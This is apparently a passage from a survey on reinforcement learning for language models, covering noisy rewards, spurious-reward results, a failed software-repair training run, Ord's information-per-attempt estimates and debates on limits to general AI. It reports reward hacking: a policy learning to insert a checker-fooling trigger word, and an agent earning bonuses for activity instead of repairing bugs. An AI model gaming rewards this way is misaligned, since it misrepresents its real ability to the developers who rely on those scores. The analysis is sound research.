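A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. In a study of medical questions described in the same survey, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for requirements that the answers did not meet. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges who compared answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent of prompts. The trained model got better at meeting the rubric, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

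### How wrong a reward can be

Automatic checks make mistakes too. A mathematics checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a program can pass an incomplete set of tests while still containing a fault. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how many such errors GRPO can tolerate if they occur at random. The result depends on

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that earn a reward, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that do.

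Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. The checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. It therefore rewards 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. The average reward is 270/1,000 = 0.27. A correct answer receives 0.9 on average, which is 0.63 above this, and a wrong answer receives 0.2, which is 0.07 below. Training still makes correct answers more likely, because it depends on how much more reward a correct answer receives on average than a wrong one, which is J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

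If J is zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average and training has no consistent direction. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely. Rad and colleagues express this as an equation for p, here the probability of a *wrong* answer. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. The factor p²(1 − p)² again makes learning slow at very low or very high pass rates.

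To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the rewards. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

| Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
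| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matches the theory. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward correct ones. The theory also predicts that random errors slow training without lowering its final accuracy, as long as J is positive. The experiment could not test this, because it stopped after two passes through the problems. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the theory predicts that random errors also lower final accuracy, because a weaker reward signal offsets less of the penalty.

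Models also differ in how much random reward error they tolerate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, and 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30 per cent, although J was still 0.4.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "python", and 1 per cent of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99, close to ideal. But those wrong answers are always rewarded, so training makes them more common. Once every wrong answer contains the word, the false-positive rate is 100 per cent and J is zero. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a trigger of this kind reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct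 checker. The policy did not come to rely on a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small. A checker's accuracy at the start of training therefore does not reliably show whether it is safe to use as a reward.

Mistakes in the answer key fall between these cases, since they follow a pattern but the policy cannot create new ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that they are a more persistent problem than faulty checking programs, which engineers can often repair. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, replacing 10 per cent of the correct answers with the model's own mistakes lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The second drop is surprisingly small, given that with an entirely wrong answer key, correct answers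 earn nothing and J cannot be positive.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) had already reported the same puzzle. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. The random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

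*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. But if an update can raise a probability by at most 20 per cent, a token at 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, above the maximum possible probability. The limit therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but not for very common ones, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in computer code before training and did so more afterwards. If a model's existing tendencies lead to correct answers, strengthening them raises its score even though the reward contains no information.

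*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. If so, random rewards would help the model retrieve memorised answers. On newly generated calculation problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying internal layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

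Neither explanation is settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the limit on updates provides any useful learning signal. Gupta and Joshi also report evidence that the limit's effect is too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, which memorisation by Qwen would not explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question how researchers measure such gains, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

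Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts reproduced the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On 10,000 varied conversations, they barely improved the model's score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another. OLMo 3, a model without the same bias towards correct mathematics, got worse in both settings. Training on the 100 mathematics prompts reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent but left its other abilities largely intact. Training on the 10,000 conversations eventually damaged every ability tested. The two sets of prompts differed in both number and variety, so the experiment does not separate those effects.

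## Evidence from large training runs and estimates of information per attempt

Records of practical training projects cover tasks and budgets that controlled experiments rarely reach, such as repairing real software or using 100,000 hours of GPU time on one run. But they are weaker evidence about causes, because engineers change several settings at once, seldom repeat a run and publish mostly successes, and companies keep many of their compute figures secret. A record can show that a model learned or failed to learn, but usually not which factor was responsible.

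### A software-repair run that was stable but did not learn

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure in detail. The project was small by industry standards and used one or a few GPUs. A model with 14 billion parameters had to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public software. It typed commands in a sealed environment with no internet access, read the results, edited files and submitted a repair. At first the reward was 1 if the repaired software passed its tests and 0 otherwise.

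Verma went through six versions of the training program.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | Answers shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps |
| 2 | Limits on loss of variety and on movement away from the starting model | The model kept producing real answers |
| 3 | Stronger limits, new learning rate | Variety held steady but the reward fell |
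| 4 | New way of averaging over tokens, bonuses for intermediate activity | First stable reward, but early overfitting |
| 5 | A larger set of 280 to 300 bugs, constant learning rate | Collapse after 18 to 22 steps |
| 6 | Lower and falling learning rate, stronger limits, at most 10 turns per attempt | Stable for 146 steps without improvement |

Verma presents this as changing one thing at a time, but most versions changed several settings, so the record does not show which change prevented the collapse.

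In the last version, the average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. Only about 5 per cent of rollouts passed any test, which is easier than repairing the bug. Verma ranks this sparsity as the most important cause of the failure.

An average pass rate of 5 per cent doesn't by itself make learning impossible. If the model had a 5 per cent pass rate on every bug, 56 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain both a pass and a failure, which would provide plenty of updates. But if it always passed on 14 of 280 bugs and never on the rest, the average would be the same and no group would be informative. The highest rewards came from the same bugs throughout the run, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in this way.

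The bonuses added in version 4 solved the problem of identical scores by giving failed attempts different rewards. But the bonuses favoured longer output, more commands and larger edits, whether or not these helped to fix the bug. Since no reward exceeded about 0.37, the 5 per cent of rollouts that passed a test can account for only about a tenth of the average reward, and the rest came from the bonuses.

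Verma concludes that the model learned to look busy. The flat average score fits this poorly, because it should have risen if the model was getting better at earning bonuses. The model may have been earning most of the available bonuses from the start, or it may have failed to learn how to earn even those.

The run had other faults too. With only about 280 bugs, the model saw the same problems repeatedly. A single score at the end did not identify which of about ten turns had helped, and a model of this size may lack the skill to find and repair faults across a large program. The record shows that stable training was not enough. But Verma reports no run that changed only the number of bugs, only the model's size or only what the bonuses rewarded, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to sparse feedback.

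More successful systems differ in several of these respects at once. Verma points to DeepSWE, a software agent whose developers used a larger and more varied set of tasks. T1, which was rewarded for each check it passed, also used a much larger model and thousands more tasks.

Verma proposes *on-policy distillation* as a remedy. The student model makes its own attempt, a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token even if the attempt fails. The method needs a teacher that can do the task, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Verma tested it only on school mathematics, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher and the gain was too small to be statistically meaningful. It is unknown whether the method would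 have made the software-repair project succeed.

### Bits per answer

Information theory provides a common unit, the *bit*, for comparing feedback on every token with a single result at the end. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, so less likely events carry more.

Suppose a model has to give a one-token answer and gives the right one with probability p. In next-word prediction, training shows it the right token, which carries up to

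−log₂(p) bits.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only whether its own answer was right. A pass has probability p and a failure has probability 1 − p, so the average information in the result is at most

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

This quantity is the *entropy* of the result.

If p is 0.001, showing the model the right answer provides 9.97 bits. A pass also provides 9.97 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, and each failure provides just 0.0014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. Marking an attempt therefore provides an average of 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. Showing the answer provides nearly 900 times as much information. If p is 0.5, both kinds of feedback provide one bit.

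| Pass rate p | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The last row shows more bits for the pass-or-fail reward, but the extra bits describe which answer the model happened to produce. They add no information about the task, because a model given the right answer can already work out whether its own answer was right.

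The table gives another reason to select problems with a pass rate near one half. It also shows that a model can raise its pass rate 10,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.1, while every result along the way provides less than half a bit of information.

### Ord's estimate for long tasks

The one-token example leaves out the compute each attempt takes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, while next-word prediction provides feedback on every token. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this reduces the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

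His estimate rests on four assumptions:

- **About 3 bits per token in next-word prediction.** Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and a well-trained model can also use the preceding text, which leaves about 3.
- **At least 10,000 tokens per attempt at a hard reasoning problem.** The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition problem, and a later version used about 23,000.
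- **About a million tokens per attempt at a long task for an agent.** METR, an organisation that tests AI models, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens.
- **At most one bit per attempt.** This is the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward, and it requires a pass rate of one half.

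Ord checks the first figure against rough numbers for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He assumes it has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The agreement only suggests that the figure is plausible, because storage capacity does not measure how much the model learned.

The comparison then depends mostly on the length of an attempt.

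| Tokens per attempt | Bits from predicting each token | Most bits from pass or fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 | 3,000,000 |

These ratios are somewhat larger than Ord's rounded range because they include the 3 bits per token. They are calculated as if processing a token takes the same amount of compute in both kinds of training. At a pass rate of 0.001, the ratios would be almost 90 times as large.

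Ord expects the shortage of information to limit how widely models learn more than how deeply. Next-word prediction taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers had not specifically chosen. Reinforcement learning can produce great skill at a chosen task, but DeepMind found that training its Atari player on one game usually hindered learning another. Ord therefore predicts that models will show fewer surprising abilities outside the areas developers train them on.

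### What a count of bits leaves out

The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less from either source. He argues that pretraining probably comes reasonably close to its limit, since otherwise large models would store almost no information per parameter. No experiment here measures how much information from either kind of feedback ends up in a model's weights.

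Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a careless online comment may contain many bits that help with nothing else, while a passed test shows that a whole approach worked. If a base model already has several ways of solving a problem, a little information is enough to strengthen the best one. Choosing among 1,000 of them takes about 10 bits. This would help explain how Akgül and colleagues could match the results of reinforcement learning with a few hundred of a model's own answers. So little information is less likely to be enough to teach a skill the model lacks.

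Partial credit raises the maximum information per attempt. A score that counts how many of 20 checks passed has 21 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂(21) ≈ 4.4 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. The improvement looks negligible compared with the 3 million bits available from a million tokens of text.

Partial credit can matter a great deal to a learner that nearly always fails. At a pass rate of 0.001, a pass-or-fail result carries 0.011 bits. If partial credit spread the failures evenly over four scores, each attempt would carry about 2 bits, roughly 175 times as much. With the 20-switch lock, the first pass-or-fail result carries about 0.00002 bits, while the first count of correctly set switches carries about 3.2. But extra bits help only if they describe something useful. Verma's bonuses gave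 different scores to different failures, and the model still did not learn to repair software.

The estimate is therefore a good reason to expect training on long, rarely solved tasks to be expensive, but it does not predict how much a model will improve.

### How performance grows with compute

A second estimate by Ord uses measured performance. Developers can use more computation for reinforcement learning, or they can let the finished model write more tokens before answering, which uses more *inference compute* (the computation needed to run a model). Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models.

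One pair of charts shows o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching a k-fold increase in inference compute takes roughly a k²-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, or 10,000-fold for k = 100.

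A later chart gives some support for the rule. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 per cent. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same performance, which fits the rule because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Ord finds the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but he has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

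These slopes were read from one company's charts, mostly on one kind of task. They also compare different benefits, because a company pays for training once but pays for extra inference every time someone uses the model. Even a 10,000-fold increase in training can therefore be worthwhile if it starts from a small enough base. More training may also be what makes extra inference useful. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning helped mainly by letting models use much longer chains of reasoning.

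The information estimate does not explain the slope on its own. If every attempt provided 10,000 times less information throughout training, the curve would move to higher compute but its slope would stay the same. The slope becomes shallower if information becomes scarcer during training. Suppose attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If performance depends on the number of steps, this alone halves the slope.

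Ord extends the rule to larger advances. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such an increase would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By the square rule, achieving the same gain through reinforcement learning would take a million times as much training compute. This figure is sensitive to small errors in the exponent. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, the increase would be about 32,000 times.

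### Predictable curves and their ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide better evidence about the shape of the curve, because they ran the training themselves. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted the curve

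R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute used, R is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If B is 1, the model makes half of its gain by M, 91 per cent by 10M and 99 per cent by 100M. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so progress measured over a small range of compute can look steady shortly before it levels off.

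In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The results closely followed the prediction. A similar prediction worked for a larger model. Researchers can therefore use the early part of a successful run to predict the gains from more compute, at least when the model, method and set of problems stay fixed.

The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes to the curriculum or to the scaling of advantages mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better at first had lower ceilings and would fall behind with more compute. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model reached the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning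 compute.

This weakens the idea that Ord's square rule is a fixed property of reinforcement learning, since better methods can change both the slope and the ceiling. It does not show that training takes little compute, and a curve that levels off is consistent with Ord's view that returns diminish. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the method discards groups with identical scores. The fits therefore describe learning after rewards have begun to vary, and cannot be used to predict whether a model that never succeeds will start to learn.

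Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a commercial model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Over a long period of reinforcement learning, the model's performance improved by about the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor. This fits both the straight lines in OpenAI's charts and the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve, so it does not show whether the ceiling is near or distant.

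### Ord's expectations and the evidence from 2026

In late 2025, Ord thought that pretraining had stalled and that reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little added compute only for a while. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. Once the two kinds of training use equal compute, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

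Later figures confirm that training after pretraining had produced large gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares *pretraining loss* with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and the index combines performance on many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures.

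| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to later training.

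Better text prediction cannot explain these gains. But the figures do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 also write far more before they answer. The figures are therefore compatible with Ord's claim that much of the benefit comes through inference.

His view of pretraining held for the years he had seen but not for 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Using *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years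 apart, had similar losses. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The newsletter expresses doubt about this but adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Because pretraining improved again, we cannot tell from the progress of 2026 how much further reinforcement learning alone would have gone. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning continued to help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of online notes, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning. Others attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with research, and the timing fits either explanation.

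The compute figures are harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Ord's estimates. Faisal reports from Anthropic's disclosures that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That is less than ten times the roughly 10^25 that Ord gave for pretraining a leading model in 2025, and far short of a million times. Better methods evidently produced gains that, by his calculation, would have required far more compute. His calculation held methods roughly constant, so it could be right about how much compute scaling requires and still predict progress poorly.

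Neither company has published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning in these models, or how performance changed with that compute at a fixed answer length. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether the ratio of 10,000 to 100 still holds. Ord's prediction about breadth is also untested. A combined score on well-known tests does not show how much models improved in areas that developers neither trained for nor measured.

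## Arguments that objectives and feedback limit general AI

Several writers argue that limits on objectives or feedback rule out *general AI*, which could do most of the intellectual work people do, or *superintelligence*, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it. Some rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, and others argue that improvement is hard to measure or that real work is hard to practise.

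### No free lunch and general intelligence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a broad version of the argument in a 2017 essay, which he later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective:

1. Getting better at some problems makes a system worse at others.
2. A superintelligence would have to be excellent at every kind of problem.
3. Superintelligence is therefore impossible.

Hoel compares superintelligence to an organism that tolerates heat better than deep-sea bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. He argues that evolution cannot produce such an organism. Because the no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, however unlikely, he bases the first premise on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" drawn from biology and engineering. His evidence from AI was a study in which no program played well across a range of computer games.

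François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, relied on the theorems themselves in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). An *intelligence explosion* would occur if an AI slightly better than people at designing AI built a better one, which built a better one still. Chollet argued:

1. No algorithm beats chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence therefore has meaning only in relation to a specific problem, and human intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being human".
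3. Improving an agent's brain alone therefore cannot raise its intelligence indefinitely, because its body and surroundings have to develop too.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) applies the no-free-lunch theorems to the search for better AI designs. He argues that a system cannot find a better mind by searching all possible programs, because it has no information to narrow the search. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, so blind search is hopeless. But he also describes an approach in which a system uses scientific knowledge to design and test its successor. The objection does not apply to this approach, because that knowledge narrows the search, as it already does for AI developers.

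Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He uses the example of predicting coin tosses when the coin may be biased. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the right forecast for the next toss is always 50 per cent, even after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of

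(M + 1)/(M + N + 2),

where M is the number of heads so far and N the number of tails. After a thousand heads, this is 1,001/1,002.

Laplace's rule does slightly worse than a constant 50 per cent forecast if the coin is fair. The better the forecasts, the fewer bits are needed to record the results. With constant 50 per cent forecasts, 1,000 tosses take 1,000 bits. With Laplace's rule, they take on average about 1,004 bits for a fair coin and about 474 for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky adds that some predictors are more general than others in any world with patterns. Laplace's rule adapts to any fixed bias, while a person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails.

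AISafety.info, an educational website, likewise argues that general AI has to work only in our universe, where physical laws provide a great deal of structure. Yudkowsky also objects that Chollet's argument proves too much. The theorems apply to both humans and octopuses, yet humans have walked on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for. If the theorems allow that difference in ability, they also allow a similar one between humans and machines.

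A reader of Hoel's essay objected to his looser principle by pointing out that it is easy to write an algorithm that is bad at everything, so some improvements require no trade-off. Trade-offs become unavoidable only near the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Hoel, argues that many limits on evolved brains do not apply to machines. Hoel has since acknowledged that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes the theorems as uninteresting for this question but asks whether some stronger result, which nobody in this debate has proved, might show that generality is very hard to achieve.

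The surviving part of the argument is that every capable learner relies on some match between its assumptions and its world, and needs some experience to get from general assumptions to a particular skill. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that the experience has to be extensive or slow. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 started from the rules of Go and taught itself in three days to play far better than any human. But it had a perfect simulator and, by playing itself, an opponent of equal strength. It won about half its games, the rate at which a win-or-lose reward is most informative. Its success shows how fast a machine can learn with ideal feedback, but most human work does not provide feedback that good.

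### Where a fitness function gets its information

William Dembski, a mathematician who advocates intelligent design, used the theorems against evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Averaged over all fitness functions, evolution does no better than blind search.
2. Blind search could not have found organisms as complex as those alive today.
3. Evolution therefore needed a fitness function that suited it, and this function must already have contained the information that evolution appears to create.

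Dembski concludes that the information came from an intelligent designer. One program he criticized, which Richard Dawkins described in 1986, turns random letters into a line from *Hamlet* by keeping the copies that match it best. Dawkins had to put the line into the program. Similarly, whoever built the lock's display had to give it the code so that it could count the correct switches.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007) that the uniform average does not describe nature. Under that average, the fitness of a DNA sequence gives no information about the fitness of sequences that differ by one letter, so a single mutation would be as dangerous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. In reality, most mutations are not fatal, because similar DNA usually produces similar bodies. Dembski can still ask why the world is regular,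 but that is a question about the laws of physics, and the theorems give no reason to think a designer chose those laws.

An objective can also "contain" a solution that its designer does not know. Dawkins knew the line from *Hamlet*, but the people who devised the rules of Go did not know the strategies that AlphaGo Zero would find. The rules determine which moves are good without listing them. Similarly, a program can check proofs without being given them in advance. A learner can use an objective to reach such a solution, provided that it can find attempts that score differently.

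### Telling whether a change is an improvement

An AI that improves itself needs a way to score new versions of itself. Yampolskiy doubts that it can always have one:

1. To keep improving, a system has to recognise which of its modified versions are better.
2. Most changes help with some tasks and hurt with others.
3. The system would also have to test abilities beyond its own, and nobody knows how to do this.
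4. It therefore cannot reliably choose improvements, and unnoticed errors may accumulate from one version to the next.

Yampolskiy calls the second premise the "multidimensionality of optimization". His example is a choice between a program that is better at chess and one that is better at poker. His claim that no change is strictly an improvement is too strong, since a program that gives the same answers in half the time is better at everything. Whether most other changes are improvements depends on how much each task matters, as in Wolpert's formula for average performance. A developer can assign weights to a set of tasks to settle this, but the system then improves according to those weights, whether or not they match what people need.

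The third premise fails where checking is much easier than solving. Chess programs that no human can beat can still play each other, and the results show which is stronger. No comparable contest exists for advice on running a hospital, where a judge may need as much skill as the adviser and the effects may take years to appear.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property such as intelligence. He accepts that this may not matter for programs designed for a specific purpose. Developers also don't need to be certain about every program, since they can estimate how well a given program works by testing it on a sample of tasks.

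Small improvements are hard to detect even with a good sample. Suppose the old version of a system solves 50 per cent of tasks and the new one 60 per cent. If each attempts a separate random sample of 200 tasks, the expected difference is about twice its standard error, a common threshold for detecting a change. If the new version solves only 51 per cent, each needs about 20,000 tasks to reach the same threshold. Testing on that scale is practical when a task takes a minute and can be checked automatically, but not when each takes a month and needs an expert judge. A self-improving system in such a field would have to make large improvements, find tests that need less time or expert judgement, or accept many mistakes. This slows improvement but does not make it impossible.

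### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

A stronger version of this concern appears in an essay by Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields if the AI stayed inside a data centre:

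1. AI systems become good at tasks they can practise.
2. To practise, a system needs realistic problems and a reliable way to tell whether it has solved them.
3. For most work outside programming, AI companies have neither.
4. More efficient learning cannot make up for data that do not exist.
5. Simulation cannot supply the missing data either.
6. An isolated AI would therefore improve at its own tests without becoming much better at most real work.

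Reed's third premise depends on the difference between doing a task and describing it. A program consists of text, so a model that learns to predict code learns part of the job of writing it. For most other work, the only text available is commentary or advice. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes compellingly about the card game *Dominion* but doesn't play it very well, because it learned to give advice that looks good.

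Reed's fifth premise has two parts. The first is that an AI cannot determine whether its simulation is accurate unless it can check its work against the real task. The second, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the necessary information in a market comes into existence only when people make choices. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new kind of product, because customers have not yet seen it.

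Reed calls parts of the argument a guess and does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. He expects superintelligence to require wide use of AI in the economy, which would make progress slower and more visible.

A simulation can be useful without being exact. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm learned in simulation to lift a real box, once its training included random measurement errors. But the physics of moving a box is well understood, and the researchers could test the result on a real arm. A simulated market would be less reliable, though records of past purchases contain some information about future ones. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for new products, which have no such records, and for politics or war, where opponents adapt.

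Reed sees little evidence that reinforcement learning produces broad transfer of skills between fields, which would spare a system from having to practise each one. He cites Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers, and describes one engineer spending a week on each task to correct a single weakness in a model.

Language models' skills carried over between some of Sun and colleagues' puzzles but not others. GPT-6 Astra's performance in unfamiliar games is better evidence of general skill and weakens the claim that a system has to practise each task separately. But those games respond immediately to every move, unlike most of Reed's examples.

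**Learning after deployment.** An AI might be deployed without the skills it needs and then learn them quickly. Yudkowsky expects something like this, and sees no reason why learning a new skill should take an AI decades instead of days. Yampolskiy adds that people can copy software instantly, so what one copy learns could soon benefit all of them. Reed answers that researchers cannot build an excellent learning method without varied real problems to test it on. That concern is reasonable, but many different simulated problems might be varied enough.

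Even a perfect learner has to wait for results. If it takes two years to find out whether a treatment works, and each new design depends on the results of the last, five rounds take ten years. A better learner might need only two rounds, and could run many trials at once, but it could not shorten each round unless it found an earlier sign of success. Reed's conclusion is therefore most plausible for fields where feedback is slow as well as scarce.

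### Proofs of famous open problems

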